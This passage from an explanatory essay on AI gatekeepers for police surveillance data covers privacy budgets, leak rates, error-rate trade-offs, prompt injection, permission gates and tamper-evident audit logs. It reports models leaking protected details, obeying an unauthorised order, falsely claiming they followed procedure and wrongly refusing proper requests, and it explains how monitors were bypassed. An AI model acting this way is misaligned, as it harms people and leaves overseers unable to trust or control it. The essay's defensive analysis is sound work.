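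Two detectives could also ask one question each, so the gatekeeper should track the budget by case and preferably check for related questions from other cases. This conflicts with Shumailov and colleagues' first assumption, because a model that forgets every request has no record of its earlier answers. Ordinary software outside the model would have to store those answers, and the stored list would be sensitive too.

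Differential privacy defines the budget mathematically. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The ε values of successive answers add up, and the system stops answering when the total reaches a limit.

With ε set at 0.5 for each count, a standard method adds random noise that moves each count up or down by an average of two people. The detective might hear 14 and 10, or 11 and 13. The noise in the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of four, while the true difference is one, so he learns almost nothing about Lopez from the answers.

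An error of two in 40,000 doesn't matter to a planner who wants to know how many cars use a bridge. But a detective usually wants to know about one person, and the noise hides that information. At the same setting, the most accurate yes-or-no answer the system could give about Lopez would be correct about 62% of the time, or e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), which is too unreliable to justify an arrest.

An investigation therefore needs a budget, based on its legal authority, for what the answers may reveal. The detective may ask any number of questions about the pickup on the two approved nights, because the answers together can't reveal more of its movements than he was entitled to see. The gatekeeper should also check whether a new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something about somebody else. This is easy for two overlapping counts, but no software can account for everything the detective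 has learned elsewhere.

### How well models keep a secret

When the gatekeeper answers in sentences, the model can leak information in many more ways. Duddu and He built a working version of the trusted-intermediary idea and measured how often it leaked, using three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain names and places. In another, several parties submitted private lists, and the model was allowed to reveal only which categories the lists had in common.

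Without protection, the models revealed protected details in 49% to 100% of their answers to prompts designed to extract them. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such prompts, and had a second model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. With both safeguards, the rate fell to 1% to 4%, and was at most 5% for roundabout requests, such as asking the model to describe a name or spell it out. On the task with the lists, one model also leaked in answers to people who weren't trying to extract anything, at a rate of 21% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

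The safeguards lowered one model's score on comparing lists from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. An answer that needed rewriting took about 40 seconds, compared with two or three seconds without the checks, a delay a detective could easily accept.

These results are encouraging, but a leak rate of a few percent matters if the user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, fifty attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one leak. The true rate may also be higher, because the model that checked the answers for leaks, Qwen3-8B, also judged afterwards whether they had leaked, at least where the leak was a paraphrase. It could easily miss the same paraphrase twice. Duddu and He also gave the system a list of what to protect. Nobody has such a list for a street full of strangers, so a gatekeeper would have to work out for itself which details identify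 a bystander. Larger models may do this better, but the experiment didn't include any.

When a yes or no is enough, the gatekeeper can avoid most of this by having ordinary software reject any other output, so the answer can't contain a name.

### Faces, voices and summaries

Blurring faces, the familiar way to mask video, leaves other identifying details visible. A neighbour may recognise a coat or a dog, and police can already search footage by clothing with tools like Flock's FreeForm. Gait can also identify people. In 2003 DARPA was comparing six universities' methods of gait recognition, and had concluded that adding gait could improve face recognition. The gatekeeper could remove bystanders completely, but software would then have to fill the gaps with pavement that the camera never recorded. Footage altered this way may be acceptable for finding a lead, but is much less acceptable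 as evidence.

Sound is harder to mask because the voice identifies the speaker. Software can change the pitch, but the accent, the turns of phrase and the names people call each other remain. A transcript removes the voice but introduces errors. If the software transcribes "I didn't hit him" as "I did hit him", a denial becomes a confession. Even a correct transcript loses the tone that shows a threat was a joke.

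A summary can reveal the least or the most of any kind of answer, depending on the details it includes. "The caller discussed a debt with a relative" protects the relative's identity, but replacing "a relative" with "his brother, the town's only dentist" identifies him. A model can also merge two speakers into one or report an agreement that nobody made, and the detective can't notice the error because he hasn't heard the call. The gatekeeper should therefore link each statement in a summary to the exact time in the recording that supports it. The detective still couldn't open the recording, but an authorized reviewer could listen to that part and correct the summary before anyone acts on it.

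### The full record at trial

An answer that is enough to direct an investigation may not be enough to convict someone. Suppose the gatekeeper reports that the pickup was at the junction at eleven, and prosecutors charge its owner. His lawyer will want to see the original image, because the software may have read an 8 as a B. The lawyer will also want the footage from before and after, which might show a second grey pickup. Trask and colleagues, in describing bundling, make the general point that people often can't trust one piece of information without the others around it.

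Masking can also remove evidence that would clear the defendant. The gatekeeper rightly cut out the man leaving the bar as a bystander in the detective's investigation, but he may be the defence's only witness.

The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires US prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it could affect the verdict or the sentence. Later decisions extend this duty to favourable evidence known to the police. If only software has reviewed the footage, a prosecutor could argue that nobody knew what was in it. Courts should reject that argument, because otherwise agencies could use a gatekeeper to avoid learning of evidence they would have to disclose.

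Whenever the gatekeeper releases an answer, it should keep a sealed copy of the original records it used and the surrounding footage until the case and any appeals are over. Otherwise, routine deletion would destroy the material before a defence lawyer is appointed. A judge could open the copy for the defence and order the lawyers not to share it. Bystanders would lose some privacy, but only in the few cases that reach court, and only to people a judge can punish for misusing what they see.

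## How often an AI applies the rules correctly, and whether it can be manipulated

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of mistake, and each needs its own measure. The wrongful release rate is the share of improper requests it approves, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of proper requests it refuses. If officers send it 200 improper requests and it releases data for 10 of them, its wrongful release rate is 5%, however many proper requests it also handled.

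A single accuracy figure, the share of all decisions that were right, doesn't show how often a model wrongly grants requests and how often it wrongly denies them. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports both error rates for small models that decided whether an employee's role entitled them to an answer. BERT Large, an old model, was right 81% of the time, but it granted 43% of the unauthorised requests while denying only 5.5% of the authorised ones.

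Developers can usually make an AI wrongly block fewer legitimate actions by accepting that it will miss more improper ones, or the reverse. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, a second model checks each action the tool tries to take, such as deleting files, and blocks it if it goes beyond what the user asked for. The check has two stages. According to gu-log (2026), a site that restates Anthropic's test results, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. The full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overreaching ones.

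### A million requests

Suppose officers make 1,000,000 requests and 1% of them are improper. The gatekeeper stops 95% of the improper requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the proper ones.

- Of the 10,000 improper requests, it stops 9,500 and lets 500 through.
- Of the 990,000 proper requests, it refuses 19,800.

The gatekeeper therefore issues 29,300 refusals, of which 9,500, or about 32%, are correct. The rest go to officers who were entitled to the data. Proper requests outnumber improper ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on proper requests produces many wrong refusals.

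The table compares this gatekeeper with one that approves everything and with two that have the error rates of Claude Code's gate. Those rates come from programming tasks, so the last two rows only illustrate the trade-off.

| Gatekeeper | Proper requests refused | Improper requests let through | Refusals that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10,000 | None issued | 99.0% |
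| The example above | 19,800 | 500 | 32% | 98.0% |
| Claude Code's first stage | 84,150 | 660 | 10% | 91.5% |
| Claude Code's full check | 3,960 | 1,700 | 68% | 99.4% |

The gatekeeper in the example stops 9,500 improper searches, but its overall accuracy is worse than having no gatekeeper at all. The full check is the most accurate of the four, but it lets through more than three times as many improper requests as the example does. Its 17% figure comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

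The rarer misuse is, the larger the share of refusals that are wrong. San Francisco's police reported that 0.005% of their searches, or 50 in a million, were improper. At that rate, about one in 420 of the example gatekeeper's refusals would be correct. The San Francisco count covers only searches made for outside agencies, so the real share of improper searches is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

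Officers would soon learn that a refusal usually means the software made a mistake. Some would reword the request until it passed, and others would use the emergency override or ask a supervisor. At San Francisco's volume of roughly six million searches, the example gatekeeper would issue about 176,000 refusals in a year, or 480 a day. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take a supervisor 24 hours a day. More likely, the supervisor would start approving the requests without reading them, including the 9,500 per million searches that the gatekeeper had correctly refused.

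According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users who decide for themselves approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a programming session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers had no files of their own at stake, so real users may do better. Still, the decline suggests that supervisors with a long queue of requests may become less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

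In the same data, users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the tool presented for approval. People seem to pay more attention to bigger, less frequent questions. That favours having a supervisor approve the scope of the searches once for each case rather than approve every search.

### How current models score

No public test covers the whole task of a model reading a warrant or case file, comparing it with a request for surveillance data and deciding what to release. The nearest tests each cover part of it.

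*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 307 smartphone users in deciding whether an app should get access to something on the phone, such as its location or contacts. The users made 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks, and the models agreed with the majority on 75 to 86% of the tasks. In six tasks the app clearly had no need for the data. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused access in all six, the majority of users in four, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in only three. Some models were swayed by a plausible reason, such as that a booking app is a location-based service and therefore needs the location.

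Here too, one type of error fell while the other rose. When GPT-4o received each user's own privacy preferences, it was more permissive than the user in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%, and stricter in 19.2%, up from 17.2%.

These tasks are similar in form to a surveillance request, because someone asks for data and gives a reason, and the model decides whether the reason is good enough. But the standard was what users wanted, which is much looser than a statute. Only six tasks had a clear "no", which is a very small number, and newer models have since replaced all six models that Groschupp and colleagues tested.

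Claude Code's gate is closer in another respect, because it compares an action with what somebody authorised in words. Its accuracy depends heavily on how clear the violation is. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used harder cases, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the gate missed 81% of the actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that exceeded the permitted scope (115 of 142) and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others (22 of 111). *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes many of the misses to file edits, which the gate didn't monitor.

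Anthropic has strengthened the gate since then, so the 81% figure is out of date. The gap between clear and ambiguous cases matters more for surveillance data. Ordinary code can settle an easy case, such as a request for thirty days of sightings under a three-day warrant. A gatekeeper would mostly use a model for ambiguous cases, and this gate did badly on those.

### Long rulebooks

A surveillance agency's procedures can run to dozens of pages. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow documents that long. It used 65 office tasks set in fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Ordinary code checked about 13 conditions per task, including that the agent had done nothing the handbook forbade. An attempt passed only if it met every condition.

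In July 2026 the best of 30 configurations, using Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts. Scores have risen quickly since. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists later results on this test: 52.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 44% for Grok 4.7 and 36.6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can score 52% overall even if it rarely fails any single condition. If it met each of 13 conditions 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass about 51% of attempts (0.95¹³). A gatekeeper deciding a single request would usually have fewer conditions to meet. But Panavas and colleagues found that when an agent missed only one condition, it was often a control, such as a required approval.

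Some of the failures would be serious in a gatekeeper. In one task, a handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and carried out the order anyway. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved an expense and found that the junior analyst who incurred it had also approved it. It then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the finance controller.

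Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a medical request with a lab result that was one day too old, without opening the file. It then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Nearly every failed attempt ended with a confident report like this, similar to those from the models that claimed to have run formal checks but hadn't.

Like surveillance requests, these tasks involve long rules and people who give orders without the authority to do so. But they are much longer than a single request, and none involves searching stored surveillance data. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that groups of AI agents under pressure often completed more of their tasks while breaking more of the required procedures. A department that judged its gatekeeper by how many detectives got an answer could easily choose one that breaks the rules. A fair test has to include requests that the gatekeeper must refuse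 and requests that it must grant. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that the customer-service test τ²-bench includes both.

### Legal judgements about police conduct

*Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, comes closest to the legal side of the task. To stop a pedestrian, US police need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, and officers in the city studied write a short account of those facts. Lawyers for people who had sued the city read 41,332 of these accounts, from 2012 to 2023, and recorded whether each justified the stop. Abrams and Choi then tested how well models reproduced the lawyers' answers.

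GPT-4.1, after further training on the lawyers' answers, agreed with the lawyers 90.1% of the time. GPT-5.2, a newer model that was given detailed instructions but not trained on those answers, agreed 81.5% of the time, and a law student agreed 77% of the time. The lawyers had found 80.3% of the stops lawful, so a program that always answered "lawful" would have scored almost as well as GPT-5.2.

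The two error rates are more informative, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of them. If the test sample had the same share of lawful stops as the whole, the trained GPT-4.1 classified about three in ten unlawful stops as lawful and about one in twenty lawful stops as unlawful. GPT-5.2 classified more than half of the unlawful stops as lawful. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better, but a "90% accurate" gatekeeper with these error rates would still allow many improper searches.

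Some of the disagreement is about the law itself. A lawyer for the city also judged 1,311 stops, and the two sides agreed on only 87% of them. The trained model was least confident on the stops where the lawyers disagreed most, so a gatekeeper could send cases to a person when the model's confidence is low. GPT-5.2's confidence was a much poorer guide to these disagreements.

An officer's account of a stop resembles an officer's reason for a search, and the legal standards are broadly similar. But the model saw only what the officer had written. Abrams and Choi acknowledge that officers may exaggerate and that some write better accounts than others. A high score means that the model agrees with lawyers about accounts that may be false.

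### Reworded requests and bad inputs

Two detectives with the same facts should get the same answer, even if one of them writes badly. A language model doesn't guarantee that, and the tests above mostly measure whether a decision is right, not whether it stays the same when the request is reworded. Rewording a request also gives a dishonest officer more chances to get restricted data, just as repeating it does when a model sometimes leaks.

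If the gatekeeper first converts each request into fields, rewording a request matters much less, because two wordings that produce the same fields get the same answer. Where a model has to judge the officer's explanation, the gatekeeper can store its first decision and send a second request for the same license plate to a supervisor, unless the officer has supplied a new fact.

A gatekeeper can apply a warrant correctly and still give a detective a stranger's movements if the stored records are wrong. If cameras misread one plate in a thousand, Flock's 20 billion scans a month would include 20 million sightings attached to the wrong plate. The gatekeeper can catch some of these errors by comparing the vehicle in the image with the one in the warrant. If the warrant concerns a grey pickup and the image shows a red hatchback, the gatekeeper should hold that sighting back until a person has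 checked it.

Speech causes similar problems. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes tools that transcribe body-camera audio and then use a language model to write the police report from the transcript. The report will probably repeat any transcription mistake in fluent prose, and a gatekeeper that later reads the report as part of the case file has no way to detect it. The University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* describes research that used language from New York police recordings to classify encounters as stops. The classifications were right over 80% of the time, but the figure was lower, at over 70%, for stops that officers had documented poorly.

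### How carefully judges read warrants

An AI's record should be compared with that of the people who make these decisions now. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) examined 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. From the review times and the length of the documents, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the warrants they approved.

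Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). They have a point about the approval rate, at least, because a high rate isn't enough to show that judges are careless. If officers submit only sound applications, a judge who approves 98% of them may be right every time. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, adds that the main figures leave out applications withdrawn before a judge could review them.

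The review times are harder to explain away. de Figueiredo and colleagues also read a random sample of the warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague or relied on uncorroborated evidence. Nobody has independently decided which of the 33,465 applications should have failed, so the wrongful release rate for judges is unknown. We therefore can't say whether a model would do better than a judge, but we can say that judges are a less reliable check than the law assumes.

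Judges are inconsistent too. Some were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. Reviews were also fast before the electronic system. A study of 84 warrant proceedings, published in 1985, found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

This affects any design that sends doubtful cases to a person. Abrams and Choi's trained model could reach 95% accuracy by leaving its least certain 15% of cases to lawyers. At San Francisco's volume, 15% would mean about 900,000 reviews a year, each lasting three minutes at best. The policy engine has to settle most requests first. For the rest, the model can point the reviewer to the sentence that is supposed to connect the car with the crime, or note that there isn't one. A judge can also question the officer under oath, which neither the engine nor the model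 can do.

### Manipulation

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to fool the model. A gatekeeper has to expect it from several directions.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction when it should treat it only as data. AI gatekeepers are exposed to it because they read so much text written by other people. A suspect's stored message or a document in a case file could contain instructions meant for the AI.

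An AI can be manipulated without hidden text. The vice-president's email worked on GPT-5.5 although it was an ordinary order from someone without the authority to give it, and a police request may carry a senior officer's name in the same way. However, *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, and found that the model followed precedent and wasn't swayed by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, whereas the judges had been. GPT-4o is an old model and the experiment covered a single case, but the result suggests that software may resist some appeals that work on people while giving way to others that a clerk would easily dismiss.

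A user can also split a forbidden request into parts that each look acceptable. The query budget, kept in ordinary code, defends against this.

In the best recent results, AI agents resisted nearly all prompt injection attempts. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 scenarios ten times each on AI agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic review switched on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that review. Even without the extra safeguards, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models.

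Even with zero failures in 720 attempts, the true failure rate could be about 0.4%, or higher because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. Someone who could practise on the gatekeeper itself, as any officer with a login can, would have a better chance of succeeding. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

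### Designs that limit the damage

Since no test can show that a model will never be fooled, the design should make sure that fooling it achieves little.

One way to make an AI gatekeeper harder to manipulate is to keep instructions and data apart. According to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the model that checks the tool's actions sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the files or web pages the tool has read, so text hidden in those can't reach it directly. A gatekeeper could similarly use one model to read the warrant and the request and help decide what the officer may have. Another model would read the stored footage or messages but couldn't permit anything. At worst, a suspect's message could then mislead the second model about what the message contains.

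Under this division, the deciding model never sees the case file, so it can't detect when the file contradicts the officer's story. As a compromise, separate software can extract particular facts from the file, such as who entered the plate and when, and pass only those to the model. The officer's own explanation remains a weak point because someone has to read it, so it should only supply facts for checking and never be able to change the rules.

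The second defence leaves the final decision to fixed code, as in the hybrid of model and policy engine. Panavas and colleagues recommend this for rules that must always hold. In Claude Code, the user's permission rules run before the model. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the checking model is designed never to approve. These are a weaker safeguard than fixed code, because the model can still make a mistake, while code that compares an end date with a warrant involves no discretion.

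The code has to check what is being searched for as well as which tool runs the search. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) notes that an agent can break a policy with a tool it is allowed to use, because compliance depends on which records it opens and in what circumstances. For example, an officer may be allowed to use the plate search but not to search a particular plate. *AgentPolicyForge* also reports that an update that tightened the guards cut successful attacks by 24.1% but raised the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked by 0.75 percentage points. In the example with a million requests, that increase would mean about 7,400 more wrongful refusals.

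The third defence is to give the model no more access than the request needs. For the Fresno hit-and-run, the policy engine would issue temporary permission to view only the sightings of one pickup on two nights. If someone then tricked the model into asking for a month of sightings, the database would reject the request. Models don't reliably limit their own access. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which the gate blocked.

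A model can also be trained to respect permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) found that ordinary models refused almost no unauthorised requests for information, while models trained to check authorisation first refused nearly all of them. But a new kind of request might still get such a model to reveal forbidden information it has access to. Withholding the other 28 days of sightings from the model prevents it from revealing them.

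All three defences work only if every action has to go through the gate. The file edits in *Measuring the Permission Gate* got past the checking model because it never received them. A police database may have similar gaps, such as an export function for administrators or an older search screen that still works, and an officer who finds one does not need to fool the model.

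## Audit trails: what a record of a search can prove

When a gatekeeper approves an improper search, or an officer bypasses the gatekeeper, the audit trail may be the only way to find out. In November 2026 the sheriff's office in Macon County, North Carolina, put its Flock search log online. WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county where former deputy faces* (2026) reports that the log held 13,698 searches from January 2024 onwards, and that one deputy had made 28% of them. The office had already fired him for misusing the system. His share doesn't prove that any particular search was improper, but it gives investigators a reason to examine his searches.

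### What an ordinary log contains

Flock's most detailed log is the one each agency has of its own officers' searches. The website Have I Been Flocked?, which collects such logs and is highly critical of the company, lists the log's columns in its guide *How to Request Audit Logs*. They include the officer's name, the plate, the stated reason, the case number, the number of cameras and the time of the search. One column is for plain-language prompts, such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", which 404 Media found in the data. Another is labelled "Moderation" and presumably shows how Flock's screening treated the prompt.

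None of the listed columns shows what the search returned, which is probably why San Francisco's police couldn't say which of their improper searches had produced a match.

Refused searches may be missing too, which would prevent a reviewer from seeing an officer's failed attempts. Van Pelt (2025), the website's founder, writes in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock has announced it doesn't log searches its software flags as problematic. The log of Flock's demonstration account contained blocked searches, so the practice may vary between tools.

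The system should also record changes to its settings, because one wrong setting can expose a whole camera network. In 2025, police outside California could temporarily access cameras belonging to Ventura County and some other Californian agencies. The Have I Been Flocked? article *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* quotes Flock as saying that "earlier limitations in technical logging" make it impossible to determine the cause in some cases.

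The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 data protection law for police and prosecutors, sets a minimum for logs. Article 25 requires automated systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it. Member states could give older systems until as late as 6 May 2026 to comply.

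The duty to identify recipients addresses the gap San Francisco discovered. The duty to show a justification is weaker than it sounds, because the directive's preamble says the justification should be possible to establish from the identity of the person who looked. An officer's name and posting may explain why she has access to burglary files, but not why she opened a particular one. The list of operations to be logged also leaves out refused requests.

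### What an AI-mediated request adds

The log of an AI gatekeeper has to describe a decision as well as a search. For the grey pickup in Fresno, a full entry might contain the following:

| Item in the log | Fresno example | What a reviewer could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The detective's message, the standing instructions and any extracts from the case file | Text that misled the model |
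| Model version and settings | The exact release in use that night | An update that changed decisions |
| Rule version | The plate search policy then in force | A decision under an outdated rule |
| Authority | The supervisor's approval, with its date | An approval that came after the search |
| Records examined | All sightings from 40 cameras on two nights | A search wider than the approval |
| Records withheld | Other vehicles, and one sighting with an unclear plate | Something the detective should have received |
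| Output | Four sightings of the pickup | What the detective knew, and when |
| Override | None | A bypass without an emergency |

If an auditor checks such an entry by giving the same model the same request again, the second answer may differ even if nobody has done anything wrong. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences remain because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

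In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the load on the server no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

The data may also be gone by the time of the review. Flock now recommends that agencies delete plate data after seven days unless detectives preserve it for a case, according to Langley. The vendor may also have retired the model. An auditor can replay the policy engine's part of the decision exactly if the log holds the fields and the rule. If the model and its inputs are still available, the auditor can run the request 50 times to check whether the original approval was typical. It was if the model approves the request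 49 times, but 20 approvals would mean that the officer was approved by chance.

The list of withheld records matters because the detective can't otherwise tell that a sighting is missing. If the gatekeeper misreads a plate and drops the only image of the pickup leaving town, the answer will still look complete. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI that filters records for officials with Tang dynasty court eunuchs, who started out carrying documents to the emperor and ended up deciding which ones reached him first. Niu argues that oversight depends on what an organisation can log, including what the software leaves out.

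Niu also finds that from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may be handling failures out of public view, or they may have fewer failures. The comparison doesn't show which, so the argument about filtering depends mainly on the history.

The log should refer to withheld records by number and leave out their contents. Otherwise it would become a second surveillance database about bystanders.

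### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log is poor evidence if the people it might incriminate can edit it. A Flock spokesperson told FOX6, in *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*, that the company had built an "immutable audit log" from the first day. The logs that police departments publish from Flock's system don't fit that description. van Pelt's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* compares eight downloads of the log from West Des Moines, Iowa, made in March and April 2026. Each download covers the latest 30 days, so the entries for overlapping days should have matched, but between 2.6% and 7.1% of them changed from one download to the next. In one case, a search from 20:37 on 4 March was gone a day later, and a search from 20:26 had appeared with the same reason and the same number of cameras.

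van Pelt suggests a possible innocent cause, which is that the log draws on several databases and some don't respond every time. The software may also merge similar searches and show only one of them. The public logs are less detailed than those the police use, and van Pelt hasn't confirmed that the same thing happens there. Still, someone auditing the public file couldn't distinguish these faults from tampering.

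A tamper-evident log would settle the question. It relies on a hash, which is a number of fixed length that software calculates from any piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A hash chain links the entries like this:

1. The gatekeeper writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
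2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first entry's hash, and calculates the hash of both together.
3. It treats each later entry the same way, always attaching the hash of the entry before.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the agency, such as a court clerk.

Suppose an officer later alters the plate in entry 500. The hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the copy attached to entry 501. If the officer corrects the copy, the hash of entry 501 changes too, and so on to the end of the log, where the final hash fails to match the one the clerk holds. Without this outside copy, an administrator could alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds without being detected. Entries written since the last delivery can still be changed this way, so hourly deliveries are better than monthly ones.

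To check one entry against the clerk's hash, an auditor has to recalculate every link after that entry. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until only one hash, called the root, is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need 20 rounds. The agency gives the auditor the entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. The auditor uses them to recalculate the root and compares it with the clerk's copy.

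With a common type of hash, those 20 numbers take up only 640 bytes. A defence lawyer could use them to confirm the entry about her client without seeing the other 999,999. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates.

Anyone who had the hash of a plate could work out the plate, because there are only about 78 billion possible seven-character plates and one good graphics card can hash them all in under a minute. To prevent this, the gatekeeper mixes a long random number into each entry before hashing it.

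Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree reveals a search that nobody recorded. The FBI's participants filter kept no record of its use, so a hash chain would have protected the FBI's log without showing that anything was missing. Frankle, Park and colleagues note in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) that technical means alone cannot guarantee that a log's entries match what happened. It helps if the database keeps its own count of the requests it answers. If that count is higher than the number of approvals in the gatekeeper's log, somebody has bypassed the gatekeeper. The two systems need different administrators, or one person could alter both records.

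### Proving that a secret search followed the rules

If only the police can read the log, the public has to trust their account of it, but publishing the log would warn suspects. Cryptographers have looked for ways to publish proof that searches followed the rules while keeping the searches secret.

Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed one such system around 2014, when the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and let the NSA search them under court orders. Felten summarizes the design in Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*. When a court issues an order, it publishes a sealed version that only the court and the investigator can read. The investigator can open a record only if a valid order covers it and the court has published the sealed version. The phone company need not learn which record the investigator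 opened. If somebody later challenges the search, the court can unseal the order and show everyone which record it covered.

This goes further than a hash chain because access depends on publishing the record first. The designers wrote working code and found it reasonably fast even with national-scale data. In a comment on the summary, the free software campaigner Richard Stallman objected that a government could label a journalist's source a criminal and obtain a valid warrant. The objection is fair, because the system can prove that an order existed but not that the judge was right to issue it.

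Frankle and colleagues deal with the court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data in criminal cases. US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures. Judges often seal the orders and then forget to unseal them. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such requests, proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, with basic facts such as the suspected crime. Frankle and colleagues replace the sheet with a public ledger that people can add to but not edit:

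1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date the seal expires. A commitment works like a locked box, in that nobody can see the contents yet and the judge can't swap them later.
2. The police post a commitment to their request to the company. They add a zero-knowledge argument, a piece of mathematics showing that the request matches the order without revealing what either contains.
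3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with an argument that it supplied only what the order and the request covered.

The public could then verify that an order existed, that the request and the response stayed within it, and that the court unsealed it on time. The suspect's name, the account and the data would stay hidden. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forger like that couldn't produce a valid argument at the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

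The courts could also publish national totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose a judge has issued seven orders for Google data. Software splits the seven into twelve random numbers, some of them negative, that add up to seven, and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and the twelve sums add up to the national total. Nobody can work out one judge's figure unless all twelve courts combine the numbers they received.

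The design assumes that judges record their orders honestly. It also relies on the police and the company to report each other, so if they collude and post nothing, the ledger has no record of the search. Frankle and colleagues leave it to the trial judge to catch this by checking the ledger when the data turns up as evidence. Many searches never lead to a trial, though, and a police force that runs its own database has no outside company to report it. Even an honest entry can reveal too much. In a quiet district, news that a local judge has approved some surveillance could warn a gang.

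Both systems are research prototypes, and no court is known to use either. Later work ties the record more closely to the data. Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* describes a protocol in which anyone who decrypts data necessarily creates evidence of it that they can't discard. Kaptchuk (2020) describes protected programs that run only if a public ledger contains the required entry. A gatekeeper built this way would have to write to the ledger before it could unlock any footage. It would also need a fallback for emergencies, such as a missing child, that happen while the ledger is offline.

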